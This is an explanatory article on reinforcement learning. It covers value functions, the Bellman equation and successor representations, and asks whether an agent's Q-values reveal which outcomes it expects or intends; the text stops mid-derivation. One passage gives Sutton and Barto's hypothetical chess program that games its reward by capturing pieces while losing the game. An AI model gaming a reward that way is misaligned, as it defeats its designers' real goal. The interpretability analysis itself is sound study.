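# Value functions and intended outcomes: what an agent's value estimates reveal about its aims

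## Value functions, the Bellman equation and the question of aims

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from the consequences of its actions. Everything the agent interacts with is called its environment. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent to collect as much reward as possible over time. Researchers have used this method to produce programs that master games and others that control complex physical systems, including nuclear fusion reactors.

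Many of these agents choose actions using a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a state or an action. Each estimate is a single number that sums up everything the agent expects to happen afterwards. People who build or supervise such agents would like to infer from these numbers which outcomes an agent is aiming at. Whether this is possible depends on how the numbers are calculated.

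### A robot that collects cans

The standard setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, the rewards, and a discount factor that sets how much delayed rewards count. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate it with an office robot that collects empty drink cans. The robot's state is its battery charge, either high or low. On high charge it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one. On low charge it can also return to its base to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat, the reward is −3 and someone has to rescue and recharge the robot.

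The chapter leaves the other quantities as letters, so suppose a search brings in five cans and a wait brings in one. A search started on high charge leaves the charge high or low with equal probability. A search started on low charge leaves it low half the time. Otherwise the battery runs flat, the robot collects nothing, and its charge is high again after the rescue.

The transition model gives the probability P(s′|s,a) of each next state s′, given the current state s and the action a. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" refers to in the name. The state therefore has to contain everything about the past that affects the future. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. One policy for the robot is to search when its charge is high and recharge when it is low.

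What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.5 and the robot collects five cans, spends the next step recharging and then collects five more, those three steps contribute 5 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 5 = 6.25 to its return. An agent with γ = 0 considers only the next reward, and the closer γ is to 1, the more weight the agent gives to later rewards. Discounting also keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. If every run of the task ends, γ can equal 1.

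### From returns to the Bellman equation

The value function V(s) is the average return of an agent that starts in state s and follows its policy from there. Q(s,a) is the average return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Each value of Q is called a Q-value.

A short derivation links the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it. Every term of the return after the first contains a factor of γ, so G = R₁ + γG′, where G′ is the return counted from the next state onwards. Now take the average of both sides. Once the next state s′ is given, the average of G′ is V(s′) by definition. The agent takes action a with probability π(a|s), and s′ follows with probability P(s′|s,a). Weighting each possibility accordingly gives the Bellman equation for a fixed policy:

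V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [ r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) ]

The value of a state equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, averaged over everything that might happen. For the robot that searches on high charge and recharges on low, there are two such equations:

V(high) = 5 + 0.5 × [ 0.5 × V(high) + 0.5 × V(low) ]

V(low) = 0 + 0.5 × V(high)

The only solution to these equations is V(high) = 8 and V(low) = 4. The low-charge state has a positive value even though the robot earns nothing there, because recharging leads back to searching.

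The same reasoning works for Q. Under the best policy, the agent takes whichever action has the highest value in the next state, so a maximum replaces the average over the policy's choices:

Q(s,a) = Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [ r(s,a,s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) ]

This is the Bellman optimality equation. The robot's complete table of solutions has five entries.

| Charge | Action | What can follow | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
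| High | Search | Five cans, then high or low charge with equal chance | 8 |
| High | Wait | One can, charge stays high | 5 |
| Low | Search | Half the time five cans and low charge; half the time a flat battery, a reward of −3 and high charge | 4 |
| Low | Wait | One can, charge stays low | 3 |
| Low | Recharge | No reward, then high charge | 4 |

### How an agent learns the table and acts on it

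Solving the equations directly requires the transition model, which an agent often lacks. Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, gets by with experience alone. The agent begins with an arbitrary table, often all zeros. Each time it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in s′, it moves one entry a little towards a new target:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The learning rate α sets how far an entry moves toward its target. In this example, every entry starts at zero and α = 0.1. The robot searches on high charge, finds five cans and ends up on low charge. The target is 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the entry for searching on high charge rises from 0 to 0.5. The robot then recharges. Its reward is zero, but the highest entry for high charge is now 0.5, so the target is 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the entry for recharging rises from 0 to 0.025. If the robot tries every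 action in every state enough times, and the learning rate shrinks suitably, the entries settle at the values in the table.

The algorithm uses the next state s′ to compute the target, then stores only the adjusted number. This matters for the question of aims because the entry of 0.025 contains no record that it came from a later search for cans. Monte Carlo methods, the other common family, wait until the end of a run and move each entry towards the return that actually followed, but they also store only the number.

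To use a finished table, the agent looks up the row for its current state and takes the action with the highest value. When its charge is high, the robot searches, since 8 is more than 5. When its charge is low, searching and recharging tie at 4, so it needs another rule to choose between them. During training, an agent usually takes a random action now and then so that it keeps trying alternatives. Some agents still choose at random after training, with higher-valued actions more likely.

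### One value, a whole table, a network

A single value is compatible with many explanations, so how much an observer can infer depends on how many values the observer has. Sutton and Barto give the example of an agent that moves at random on a five-by-five grid, with a reward of −1 for each bump into the edge and a discount factor of 0.9. Leaving one special square gives a reward of 10, but the square's value is only 8.8 because the agent then lands near the edge, on a square with a value of −1.3, and 10 − 0.9 × 1.3 is about 8.8. An observer who can see the whole grid and its rewards can easily work this out, but the number 8.8 alone would fit equally well with a reward of 8.8 and no rewards afterwards.

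A whole table is more informative, because the Bellman equation ties its entries to one another. Suppose an observer knows the robot's rewards, discount factor and five Q-values, but not how often a search drains the battery. If p is the chance that the charge stays high, the entry for searching on high charge must satisfy 8 = 5 + 0.5 × [ 8p + 4(1 − p) ]. The only solution is p = 0.5, so the observer can infer the battery's behaviour from the table. The solution is unique because only two states can follow the search. With three or more, one equation would no longer have a unique solution.

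Most modern agents use a neural network instead of a table, because chess positions and camera images are too numerous to list. The network takes in a state and outputs an estimated Q-value for each action. The best-known design, the deep Q-network, stores past transitions in memory and adjusts its parameters to reduce the squared difference between its output and the Q-learning target. Adjusting the parameters for one state changes the outputs for others, so the values are approximate and need not satisfy the Bellman equation exactly. This makes calculations like the one for p less reliable. However, an observer can also examine the network's internal layers, which a table does not have.

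### Which future, and which part of it

An observer who knows some or all of an agent's values might ask what future the agent expects and which part of that future it is acting to bring about. The expected future here means how likely each later state is after the agent takes a certain action, according to the estimates behind its values.

A poorly trained agent's values may rest on mistaken expectations about the future, and an observer who runs the agent many times will not see those expectations directly. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) seek the expectations themselves, meaning the agent's implicit probability for every later state. They describe the Q-value as a "bottleneck" on this information. They also argue that no general post-hoc explanation, one made from a finished agent with nothing recorded during its training, can recover it from a traditionally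 trained agent.

Even a full account of the expected future would not settle the agent's purpose. The robot that searches on low charge expects five cans half the time and a flat battery half the time. The natural reading is that it acts for the cans and accepts the risk of a rescue. Perhaps it also acts partly for the rescue, which returns it to high charge. The discounted value of high charge is 0.5 × 8 = 4, one more than the penalty for a rescue, and the Q-value of searching is 4 on either reading.

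The cans and the rescue are both expected outcomes, but an outcome is intended when the agent acts for its sake. Yau and colleagues use "intended outcome" more loosely, for any future state that their method identifies as underlying the agent's values. People distinguish intended from expected outcomes more sharply in everyday language. Malle, Knobe and Nelson (2007), in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, compare two sentences about a student: Anne studied all night because she wanted to do well, and Anne was nervous because she wanted to do well. Anne studied in order to do well, but she did not choose to be nervous, and her desire to do well simply caused it.

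Reinforcement learning's standard account of purpose is what Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising expected cumulative reward. On that view every agent has the same kind of aim, so the hypothesis does not tell us which events in the world a particular agent pursues to get its reward. This matters to designers because, as Sutton and Barto warn in the same chapter, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might find ways to capture them even at the cost of losing the game. The value of a position is a single number, so it would not show whether the program expected captures or a win.

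### Why people ask, and what they are not asking

People often explain one another's behaviour by its purposes. Yau and colleagues cite an estimate by the psychologist Bertram Malle that around 70% of everyday explanations appeal to intentions. In a later chapter in *Folk Theory of Mind*, Malle (2005) puts the share of explanations that cite the person's reasons at about 80%, counting only behaviour that people regard as intentional. These reasons are mainly desires and beliefs, from which an intention then follows. The two figures measure different things, but both suggest that purposive explanation is the usual kind.

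Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of social science research on explanation, reports an argument that people will want the same kind of explanation from machines as from other people, because they ascribe human-like traits to artificial agents. Miller also finds that people typically want to know why one thing happened instead of another, such as why a robot went home instead of searching. Two Q-values show which action scored higher, but not the difference in expected events that would answer the question. However, the fact that people look for a purpose in a machine's behaviour is poor evidence that there is one. The survey describes a well-known 1944 experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving triangles and a circle, and the viewers described the shapes as having intentions and emotions.

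Much work on explaining agents instead identifies which features of the input drove a decision. Some methods highlight the parts of a screen that most affected the choice. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, divide credit among the features an agent observes. They measure how much each feature changes a result when it becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed. They apply this separately to the agent's behaviour, outcomes and predictions. Even an explanation of outcomes in this framework is a list of influential features. The can-collecting robot observes only its charge level, so the charge level would receive all the credit for any decision, and the explanation would include neither the cans nor the rescue.

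### What the observer already has

Whether values reveal an expected future turns on four other items: the rewards, the transition model, the policy and the discount factor. The entry of 8 for searching on high charge shows how they trade off. If r is the reward for a search and p again the chance that the charge stays high, then

8 = r + γ [ 8p + 4(1 − p) ]

With r = 5 and γ = 0.5, p has to be 0.5. An observer who does not know the reward cannot determine p, because a search that yields four cans and never drains the battery also gives 8, as does one that yields six cans and always drains it. If the reward is known but the discount factor is not, the same entry could belong to a patient agent that expects searching always to drain its battery (γ = 0.75, p = 0) or to an impatient agent that expects searching never to drain it (γ = 0.375, p = 1). Other entries in the table may rule out some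 of these possibilities, but only with further assumptions about what the other actions do.

Developers generally know the rewards and the discount factor, since they set them. They may also have a simulator that supplies the true transition model, but the agent's expectations are the transition probabilities implied by its values, and these can differ from the true ones. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, therefore take the Q-values, policy, rewards and discount factor as given and solve for the implied transition model. They note that the policy usually follows from the Q-values, so in practice the Q-values and rewards are often enough.

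The robot on low charge is an exception. Its two best actions, recharging and searching, have the same value. A robot that always recharges when low on charge therefore has exactly the same Q-table as one that always searches, even though only the one that searches ever needs rescuing.

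## How a value splits into expected visits and rewards

The robot that always recharges on low charge and the one that always searches have the same Q-table but will spend their time differently. An observer can see the difference by splitting each Q-value into two factors: how often the agent expects to take each action in each state, and how much reward the action brings each time. This split follows from the Bellman equation.

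### Unrolling the Bellman equation

Write r(s,a) for the average immediate reward of taking action a in state s. Under a fixed policy, the Bellman equation for Q is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) Σₐ′ π(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′)

Every pair of a state and an action has its own equation, and matrices express them all at once. Let Q and r now stand for columns of numbers with one entry per pair. The matrix P has a row for each pair and a column for each possible next state, and its entries are the transition probabilities. The matrix Π applies the policy. It has a row for each state and a column for each pair, and its entries are the probabilities π(a|s), with zeros wherever the pair belongs to a different state. The product PΠ holds the probability of moving from any pair to any other in one step, so the equations become

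Q = r + γPΠQ

Replacing the Q on the right with the whole right-hand side, over and over, gives

Q = r + γPΠr + (γPΠ)²r + (γPΠ)³r + …

The first term is the reward now, the second is the discounted reward expected one step later, and so on. Millidge (2025), in *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations*, derives the corresponding result for states by treating the sum as a geometric series. For ordinary numbers smaller than 1, the series 1 + x + x² + … equals 1/(1 − x). For matrices, an inverse takes the place of the division:

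Q = (I − γPΠ)⁻¹ r = Hr

Here I is the identity matrix. The series converges because no row of PΠ sums to more than 1, so the terms shrink at least as fast as the powers of γ.

H is the visitation table. Most papers call it the successor representation, after a 1993 paper by Peter Dayan that introduced a version for states alone.

### What the entries count

Each entry of H adds up the chances of reaching one particular pair at every future step:

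H(s,a; s′,a′) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s′, aₜ = a′ | s₀ = s, a₀ = a)

This is the expected number of times the agent will take action a′ in state s′, where a visit t steps ahead counts as γᵗ of a visit. The sum starts at t = 0, so the current pair counts as one full visit. Some papers start one step later, including *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues, 2025), whose tables therefore have different entries for the same behaviour.

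The rows below are for searching on high charge, for the two robots, with a discount factor of 0.5. A search on low charge has an average reward of (5 − 3)/2 = 1.

| Action | Recharges when low: visits × reward | Searches when low: visits × reward |
|---|---|---|
| Search on high charge | 1.6 × 5 = 8 | 1.5 × 5 = 7.5 |
| Recharge on low charge | 0.4 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Search on low charge | 0 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
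| Q-value | 8 | 8 |

The two cases have the same Q-values but different visits. In both, the visits add up to 2. In a task without end, the agent is at exactly one pair at each step, so the probabilities at that step sum to 1. The whole row therefore sums to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 when the discount factor γ is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9.

Multiplying a row of H by 1 − γ turns it into a probability distribution. Millidge points out that the same distribution appears in personalised PageRank, a method for ranking web pages. A walker follows links at random and, with probability 1 − γ at each step, jumps back to the starting page. The long-run share of time the walker spends on each page matches the rescaled row.

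In *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*, Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021) also interpret each entry of H as the value the agent would have if the reward were 1 at the corresponding place and 0 everywhere else. H therefore holds a separate value function for every place the agent might reach, and an ordinary value function is a weighted sum of them, with the rewards as weights.

### A corridor with one reward

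An agent moves through a corridor of three states, s₀, s₁ and s₂, always stepping forward. Stepping forward from s₂ brings a reward of 10 and ends the run. No other step brings a reward, and the discount factor is 0.9. Each state has only one action, so the table needs only one column per state. It shows the visits expected from each state and the values that result from three different sets of rewards, listed in the order s₀, s₁, s₂.

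| Starting state | Visits to s₀, s₁, s₂ | Value, rewards (0, 0, 10) | Value, rewards (0, 9, 0) | Value, rewards (8.1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 1, 0.9, 0.81 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| s₁ | 0, 1, 0.9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| s₂ | 0, 0, 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The first row of visits sums to 2.71 instead of 10 because the run ends after three steps. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado, 2025) handles endings by setting a terminal state's row of the transition matrix to zero, so that no state follows it.

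With the original rewards, the value of s₀ is 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, all of it from s₂. The visits alone would not show this, since s₁ has a larger entry than s₂ but contributes nothing. To see where a value comes from, an observer needs to multiply each state's visits by its reward.

An observer cannot tell from the value of s₀ alone where the reward is, because that value is 8.1 whether the reward is 10 at s₂, 9 at s₁ or 8.1 at s₀. The values of all three states together do distinguish these cases if the observer knows the dynamics, the policy and the discount factor. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives r = Q − γPΠQ, so in the corridor each reward is a state's value minus 0.9 times the next state's value. The values 8.1, 9 and 10 therefore give rewards of 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0, 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 and 10, and no other rewards fit. An observer who does not know the dynamics cannot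 be sure of these rewards, because the same three values would also fit an environment in which every step ends the run and gives an immediate reward of 8.1, 9 or 10.

### Learning the visits from experience

An agent without the transition probabilities can learn H much as it learns Q, because H has a Bellman equation of its own:

H = I + γPΠH

The identity matrix takes the place of the rewards. It counts the current visit, and the second term adds the discounted visits expected from the next pair. Tse and colleagues give the learning rule for states and trace it to Dayan's paper. For pairs, when the agent takes action a in state s, lands in s′ and would next take action a′, every entry in the row for (s,a) moves towards a target:

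H(s,a; x) ← H(s,a; x) + α [ 1(x = (s,a)) + γH(s′,a′; x) − H(s,a; x) ]

Here x ranges over all state-action pairs, and 1(x = (s,a)) is 1 for the current pair and 0 for the rest. The rule has no reward term, so learning can begin before the agent has found any reward, as Blier and colleagues stress.

Suppose every entry starts at zero, α is 0.1, and the agent walks the corridor three times. On the first walk, each state's entry for itself rises to 0.1. On the second, s₁'s entry for s₂ rises to 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. On the third, s₀'s entry for s₂ rises to 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.009 = 0.00081. After the same three walks, a Q-learning agent has a value of 0.0081 for s₀, ten times that entry. The matching row of H shows that this value came from s₂.

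This agreement holds at every step of learning, as long as the two tables start consistent and use the same transitions and learning rate, and each pair has a fixed reward. Multiplying the update rule for H by the rewards gives the update rule for Q. Yau and colleagues' belief maps, which record an agent's expected futures during training, depend on this agreement.

H gives the expected visits under only one policy. Multiplying H by new rewards therefore shows what the agent would earn if it kept following that policy, which may be far less than the most it could earn.

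### Versions for large state spaces

The table grows quickly. An agent with four actions on a five-by-five grid has 100 pairs, so H already has 10,000 entries. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the list of places with a shorter list of features. Each transition has a feature vector φ(s,a,s′), and the reward has to be a weighted sum of the features:

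r(s,a,s′) = φ(s,a,s′) · w

The successor features ψ(s,a) are the expected discounted totals of each feature under the policy, and the Q-value is ψ(s,a) · w. The successor features satisfy a Bellman equation with the features in place of the reward.

For the can-collecting robot, two features are enough: the number of cans, with weight 1, and the number of rescues, with weight −3. Starting with a search on high charge, recharging when low gives an expected discounted total of 8 cans and no rescues. Searching when low gives 8.75 cans and 0.25 rescues, which has the same value, since 8.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 8. These totals are easier to interpret than the expected visits, because visits to "search on low charge" include both successful searches and those that run the battery flat, while features of whole transitions distinguish the two.

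Barreto and colleagues note that the condition on rewards excludes nothing, since one of the features could be the reward itself. That is true, and it suits their purpose, which is to reuse what an agent has learned when the rewards change. But it would be useless to an observer interested in the agent's expected future, because if the only feature is the reward, ψ is just the Q-value again. They also observe that there is no point in having more features than rewarded transitions. In the corridor, that leaves one feature, the final step, so ψ no longer includes the passage through s₁. How much an observer can learn from successor features therefore depends on which features someone has chosen.

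Many systems learn the features too. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) train an agent to cross a maze while limiting its time in certain costly cells. Their network predicts both rewards and costs as weighted sums of the same learned features. When the costly cells move, the agent often needs little more than new weights, and it adapts within a few interactions. Part of the training encourages the features to retain enough information to reconstruct the state and action, but a learned feature still need not correspond to any event a person would name, such as a rescue.

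Successor measures don't require picking features in advance. In a continuous space, the chance of reaching any exact point is usually zero, so a successor measure gives the expected discounted time the agent will spend in any region. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) defines it for regions of states and actions. The measure gives the Q-value for any bounded reward function, even one that isn't a weighted sum of chosen features.

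A computer has to store the measure in finite form, so Touati and Ollivier approximate it by multiplying two learned vectors of d numbers each, one for the starting pair and one for the destination. In a finite environment, a large enough d makes this exact. A smaller d loses some information about the reward, and the method treats any reward unrelated to the destination vectors as zero. In their experiments, the approximation preserved long-range behaviour but blurred rewards locally. An observer might therefore learn which part of a maze an agent expects to reach, but not which of two neighbouring squares it expects to end up on.

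Expected visits also depend on which policy they describe. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) proposes a variant based on the successor measure of the policy that gathered the training data. Lawson and colleagues show that when several policies gathered the data, some methods learn a mixture of their visits. In either case, the learned visits may not match those of an agent that later behaves differently.

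### What expected visits leave out

Expected visits are averages, so they don't show which events occur together. Suppose two delivery robots can each bring a left shoe after one step and a right shoe after two. The first brings both shoes half the time and neither the other half. The second always brings exactly one shoe, left or right with equal probability. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected discounted number of deliveries for both robots is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the left shoe and 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.405 for the right. Their rows of H from the start state are therefore identical, although only the first robot ever delivers a pair.

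Discounting also combines likelihood and delay into one number. In the corridor, s₀'s entry for s₂ is 0.81 because the agent is certain to arrive in two steps, but a 90% chance of arriving in one step would give the same entry. The rest of the row does not always distinguish the two cases. For example, a different agent might go from s₀ straight to s₂ with a 90% chance and to s₁ otherwise. From s₂ it always moves to s₁. At each step in s₁, it has a 10% chance of staying and otherwise finishes. Its expected visits from s₀ are also 1, 0.9 and 0.81, but it usually reaches s₂ before s₁.

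An observer with the whole of H can do better, as can one with the whole Q-table. In the shoe example, the row that starts from the delivery of a left shoe has an entry of 0.9 for the right shoe in the first robot's table and 0 in the second's. More generally, inverting an exact table gives the one-step probabilities, PΠ = (I − H⁻¹)/γ, from which the observer can calculate the probability of any sequence of events. Large systems use successor features and compressed successor measures, which generally do not allow this.

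### Keeping the separate futures

Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues (2024), in *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation*, keep more of this information. Each possible run has its own set of discounted visits, and their distributional successor measure records how likely each set is. They illustrate it with a T-shaped maze in which the agent walks to the fork and then turns back with probability 1/6, goes right with probability 1/2 or goes left with probability 1/3. The distributional successor measure keeps a separate set of discounted visits for each of the three routes, along with its probability, whereas an ordinary successor measure averages them into one.

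This separates the two shoe robots, since one has a future with both shoes and the other does not. It also separates a guaranteed visit in two steps, which always counts 0.81, from a 90% chance of a visit in one step, which counts either 0.9 or 0. Some ambiguity about order remains because each map is still a discounted total. With a discount factor of 0.5, a run that visits X at the next step and Y at every step after that totals 0.5 for each, and so does a run that visits Y first and X at every step after.

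Wiltzer and colleagues learned the distribution by training a group of generative models together, each of which produces samples from one possible future. They tested the method on a swinging pendulum and on a grid where wind pushes the agent towards the corner of whichever quadrant it is in. On the grid, the models learned distinct futures, while models trained independently all predicted roughly the same average. On the pendulum, the method predicted the spread of returns for reward functions it had not seen in training, more accurately than simulating runs step by step with a learned transition model. Also on the grid, it correctly found that one policy had the higher average return while a second did better in the worst 40% of cases. No method based on expected visits alone can make both comparisons, because expected visits give only the average return. Both environments are small, and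 the results do not show how many distinct futures such models could learn in a complex one.

The method also requires the reward to be a fixed function of the state. If the reward is partly random, its randomness may be linked to what happens next, and multiplying visits by average rewards loses that link. This happens with the robot that searches on low charge, because the outcome of the search also determines its next charge level. A designer could fix this by making "battery flat" a separate state. *Distributional Successor Features Enable Zero-Shot Policy Optimization* (Zhu et al., 2024) applies a similar idea to successor features and tests it on simulated robots. Its method learns the range of feature totals that the policy that generated a dataset can produce, and a policy that aims for a chosen total.

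## Why different expected futures can give the same value

Anyone who knows an agent's expected visits and rewards can multiply them to get its values. An observer usually has to work in the other direction, inferring unknown visits from known values and rewards. This is like trying to work out what is in a shopper's basket from the total bill and a list of prices. Different expected visits can give the same value, just as many different baskets can have the same total price.

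Different expected futures can have the same value for two reasons. The agent may later have several equally good options, so its value estimates are the same whichever option it takes. Or an action may have several possible results, and very different probabilities for those results may produce the same average value.

### Two branches with the same value

Yau and colleagues illustrate the problem of equally good options with a small example. An agent starts in state s₀ and chooses twice between two actions, a₀ and a₁. The first choice brings no reward and takes the agent to s₁ or s₂. The second brings a reward of 1 or 2 and ends the run. Rewards are not discounted.

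| First action | Next state | Reward for a₀ there | Reward for a₁ there | Q-value of the first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | s₁ | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| a₁ | s₂ | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The agent can earn 2 by taking a₀ twice or by taking a₁ twice. Both first actions therefore have a Q-value of 2, so V(s₀) is also 2. An observer who sees only that number cannot tell whether the agent will pass through s₁ or s₂.

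Yau and colleagues generalise from this example in their Theorem 1, which states that whenever a Markov decision process has more than one optimal policy, no post-hoc explanation can recover the future the agent expects. They argue in particular that nobody can work out from the values which different states the agent expects if it selects one action over another. They also use the example to rule out the shortcut of training a second program to predict an agent's behaviour from that of earlier agents with similar Q-values. Two agents with identical Q-values can take different branches, so the behaviour of one may be a poor guide to the other's.

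### How much the example proves

The proof of the theorem is this one example. When Yau and colleagues submitted the paper to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, one reviewer objected that it was "just giving one counterexample", which shows only that post-hoc explanation sometimes fails. The reviewer added that even this weaker result would cast doubt on the usefulness of such explanations. Another reviewer found the theorem straightforward but thought it might have profound implications for how people should interpret agents.

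In their reply, the authors accepted the narrower reading. They agreed that the theorem shows no general explainer can always be right, and that a post-hoc explanation is sometimes correct. They also pointed out that for any given agent there is a trivial explainer that describes that agent exactly and no others. The final paper still kept the general wording.

The narrower reading is right because the general claim has simple exceptions. For example, a game might have two buttons that both end it in the same final state with a reward of 1. The game has two optimal policies, but an observer who knows the rules can say exactly which state will follow.

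Even in the two-branch example, an observer who has the whole Q-table and knows where each action leads can tell what the agent expects from each first action. After a₀ the agent is in s₁, where its Q-values are 2 and 1, so it will take a₀ again. After a₁ it is in s₂, where it will take a₁ again. The only remaining ambiguity is which first action the agent will take.

A tie causes more trouble when it comes later. Suppose we add a state before s₀ whose only action leads to s₀. That action has a Q-value of 2, but afterwards the agent might go through s₁ always, never, or some fraction of the time. All these policies are optimal and give the same Q-table. The can-collecting robot's tie between recharging and searching on low charge is another example. Yau and colleagues note that longer chains of similar choices make the problem worse. Ten two-branch choices in a row would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024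 equally good routes.

Exact ties depend on coincidences in the rewards. If one of the rewards of 2 in the example were 2.01, its branch alone would be best. But tasks with a regular layout have many such coincidences. On an open five-by-five grid, 70 different shortest routes connect opposite corners, and they all have the same value if only route length matters. Yau and colleagues found a tie in an agent they had trained to drive a taxi around a small grid. In one position, its best and second-best actions belonged to two different plans that were equally good.

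While an agent is still learning, entries that will eventually tie are seldom exactly equal. Suppose every entry starts at zero, the learning rate is 0.1, and the agent has collected the reward of 2 twenty times from s₁ and ten times from s₂. The two entries are then about 1.76 and 1.30, so the agent prefers s₁. With more practice, both entries approach 2, and the agent's preference may switch back and forth. If it does, the value of an earlier state blends targets computed when the agent preferred s₁ with targets computed when it preferred s₂.

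### Simulating the agent

An observer who knows the true transition model can predict the agent's future from its Q-table if no actions tie for the highest value. The observer finds the highest entry for the current state, looks up where that action can lead, and repeats this for each possible next state.

For example, suppose the penalty for rescuing the can-collecting robot is 4 instead of 3. Searching on low charge is then worth 3.5 and recharging is still worth 4, so the tie disappears. The robot will recharge when its charge is low and search when it is high, and searching leaves the charge high or low with equal probability. If it starts on high charge, the chance that it is on high charge is 50% after one step, 75% after two and 62.5% after three. The observer can continue for as many steps as needed and add up the discounted probabilities to get the visitation table. This also works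 when there are ties if the observer knows how the agent breaks them, for instance by always taking the first action on its list.

The reviewer who questioned the theorem also asked what the paper's method, which records belief maps during training, adds to simulating the agent, which the reviewer called "a pretty easy thing to do". A simulation shows what the agent will do, but not any mistaken expectation behind it. A robot that happened to run its battery flat in most of its early searches might learn values that overstate the chance of needing a rescue. It might avoid searching for that reason, but a simulation would show only that it recharges.

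To find that expectation, the observer has to infer the probabilities from the agent's value estimates instead of using the true transition model. More than one set of probabilities can fit those estimates, even when the agent has no ties.

### One action with three outcomes

A delivery drone can either fly or stay at its base. If it flies, the run ends when it reaches the customer for a reward of 10, leaves the parcel at a depot for a reward of 5, or loses the parcel and gets nothing. Flying has a Q-value of 5 and staying has a Q-value of 4, so flying is the only optimal action.

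An observer knows these rewards and values and wants to know how likely the drone's values make each outcome. Call the three probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. They have to add up to 1, and the average reward has to equal the Q-value:

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = 1

10p₁ + 5p₂ + 0p₃ = 5

These are two equations with three unknowns. The second gives p₂ = 1 − 2p₁, and the first then gives p₃ = p₁. If t stands for the chance of reaching the customer, the probabilities are (t, 1 − 2t, t). None of them can be negative, so t can be anything from 0 to 0.5.

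| t | Reaches the customer | Leaves parcel at depot | Loses parcel | Q-value of flying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 5 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 5 |

At one extreme, the drone is certain to go to the depot. At the other, it never goes there and has an even chance of losing the parcel. No tie is involved, and changing the rewards slightly would not help because there would still be only two equations.

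The value does rule out some possibilities. The drone cannot have more than a 50% chance of losing the parcel, because the other outcomes could not then bring the average up to 5. Values near the top or bottom of the range are more informative. If flying had a Q-value of 9, the chance of reaching the customer would have to be between 80% and 90%, and if it had a Q-value of 10, the drone would be certain to reach the customer.

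### Counting what one value leaves open

The same reasoning applies to actions that don't end the run. What matters about each possible next state is the reward for getting there plus the discounted value of being there:

M(s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)

An observer with the rewards, discount factor, policy and Q-table can calculate M for every possible next state. The Bellman equation then becomes

Q(s,a) = Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) M(s′)

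The Q-value is therefore an average of known numbers weighted by unknown probabilities. If n next states are possible, their n probabilities must add up to 1 and the weighted average must equal the Q-value. These two equations usually leave n − 2 free dimensions. With two next states, as when the can-collecting robot searches, the equations determine both probabilities. With three, as for the drone, the solutions lie along a line, and with four they fill part of a plane.

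In some cases, the Q-value constrains the probabilities less or more than usual. If every next state has the same M, any probabilities give the right average, so they can vary in n − 1 dimensions. If the Q-value equals the highest M, and only one next state has that M, the action must lead to that state with certainty.

A five-by-five grid with four actions has 100 pairs of a state and an action. If an observer cannot rule out any square as the next one, each pair has 24 free probabilities, for a total of 2,400. The Q-table gives one equation per pair, which leaves 2,300 free dimensions. Even if the observer knows that each action either leaves the agent where it is or moves it to one of four neighbouring squares, three dimensions usually remain for each pair away from the edges.

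Letcher and colleagues describe a transition model that fits an agent's values as a belief the agent might hold about its environment. When many models fit, the values alone give no reason to attribute one to the agent over another.

### More values for the same rewards

Letcher and colleagues prove that collecting more values from agents with the same rewards but different policies or discount factors can completely fail to settle the matter. They construct an environment with a starting state and three outcome states. Once the agent reaches an outcome state, it stays there forever, receiving the same reward at every step.

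Let the three rewards be r₂, r₃ and r₄. Now shift the probabilities of the three outcomes by amounts in the proportions

(r₃ − r₄, r₄ − r₂, r₂ − r₃)

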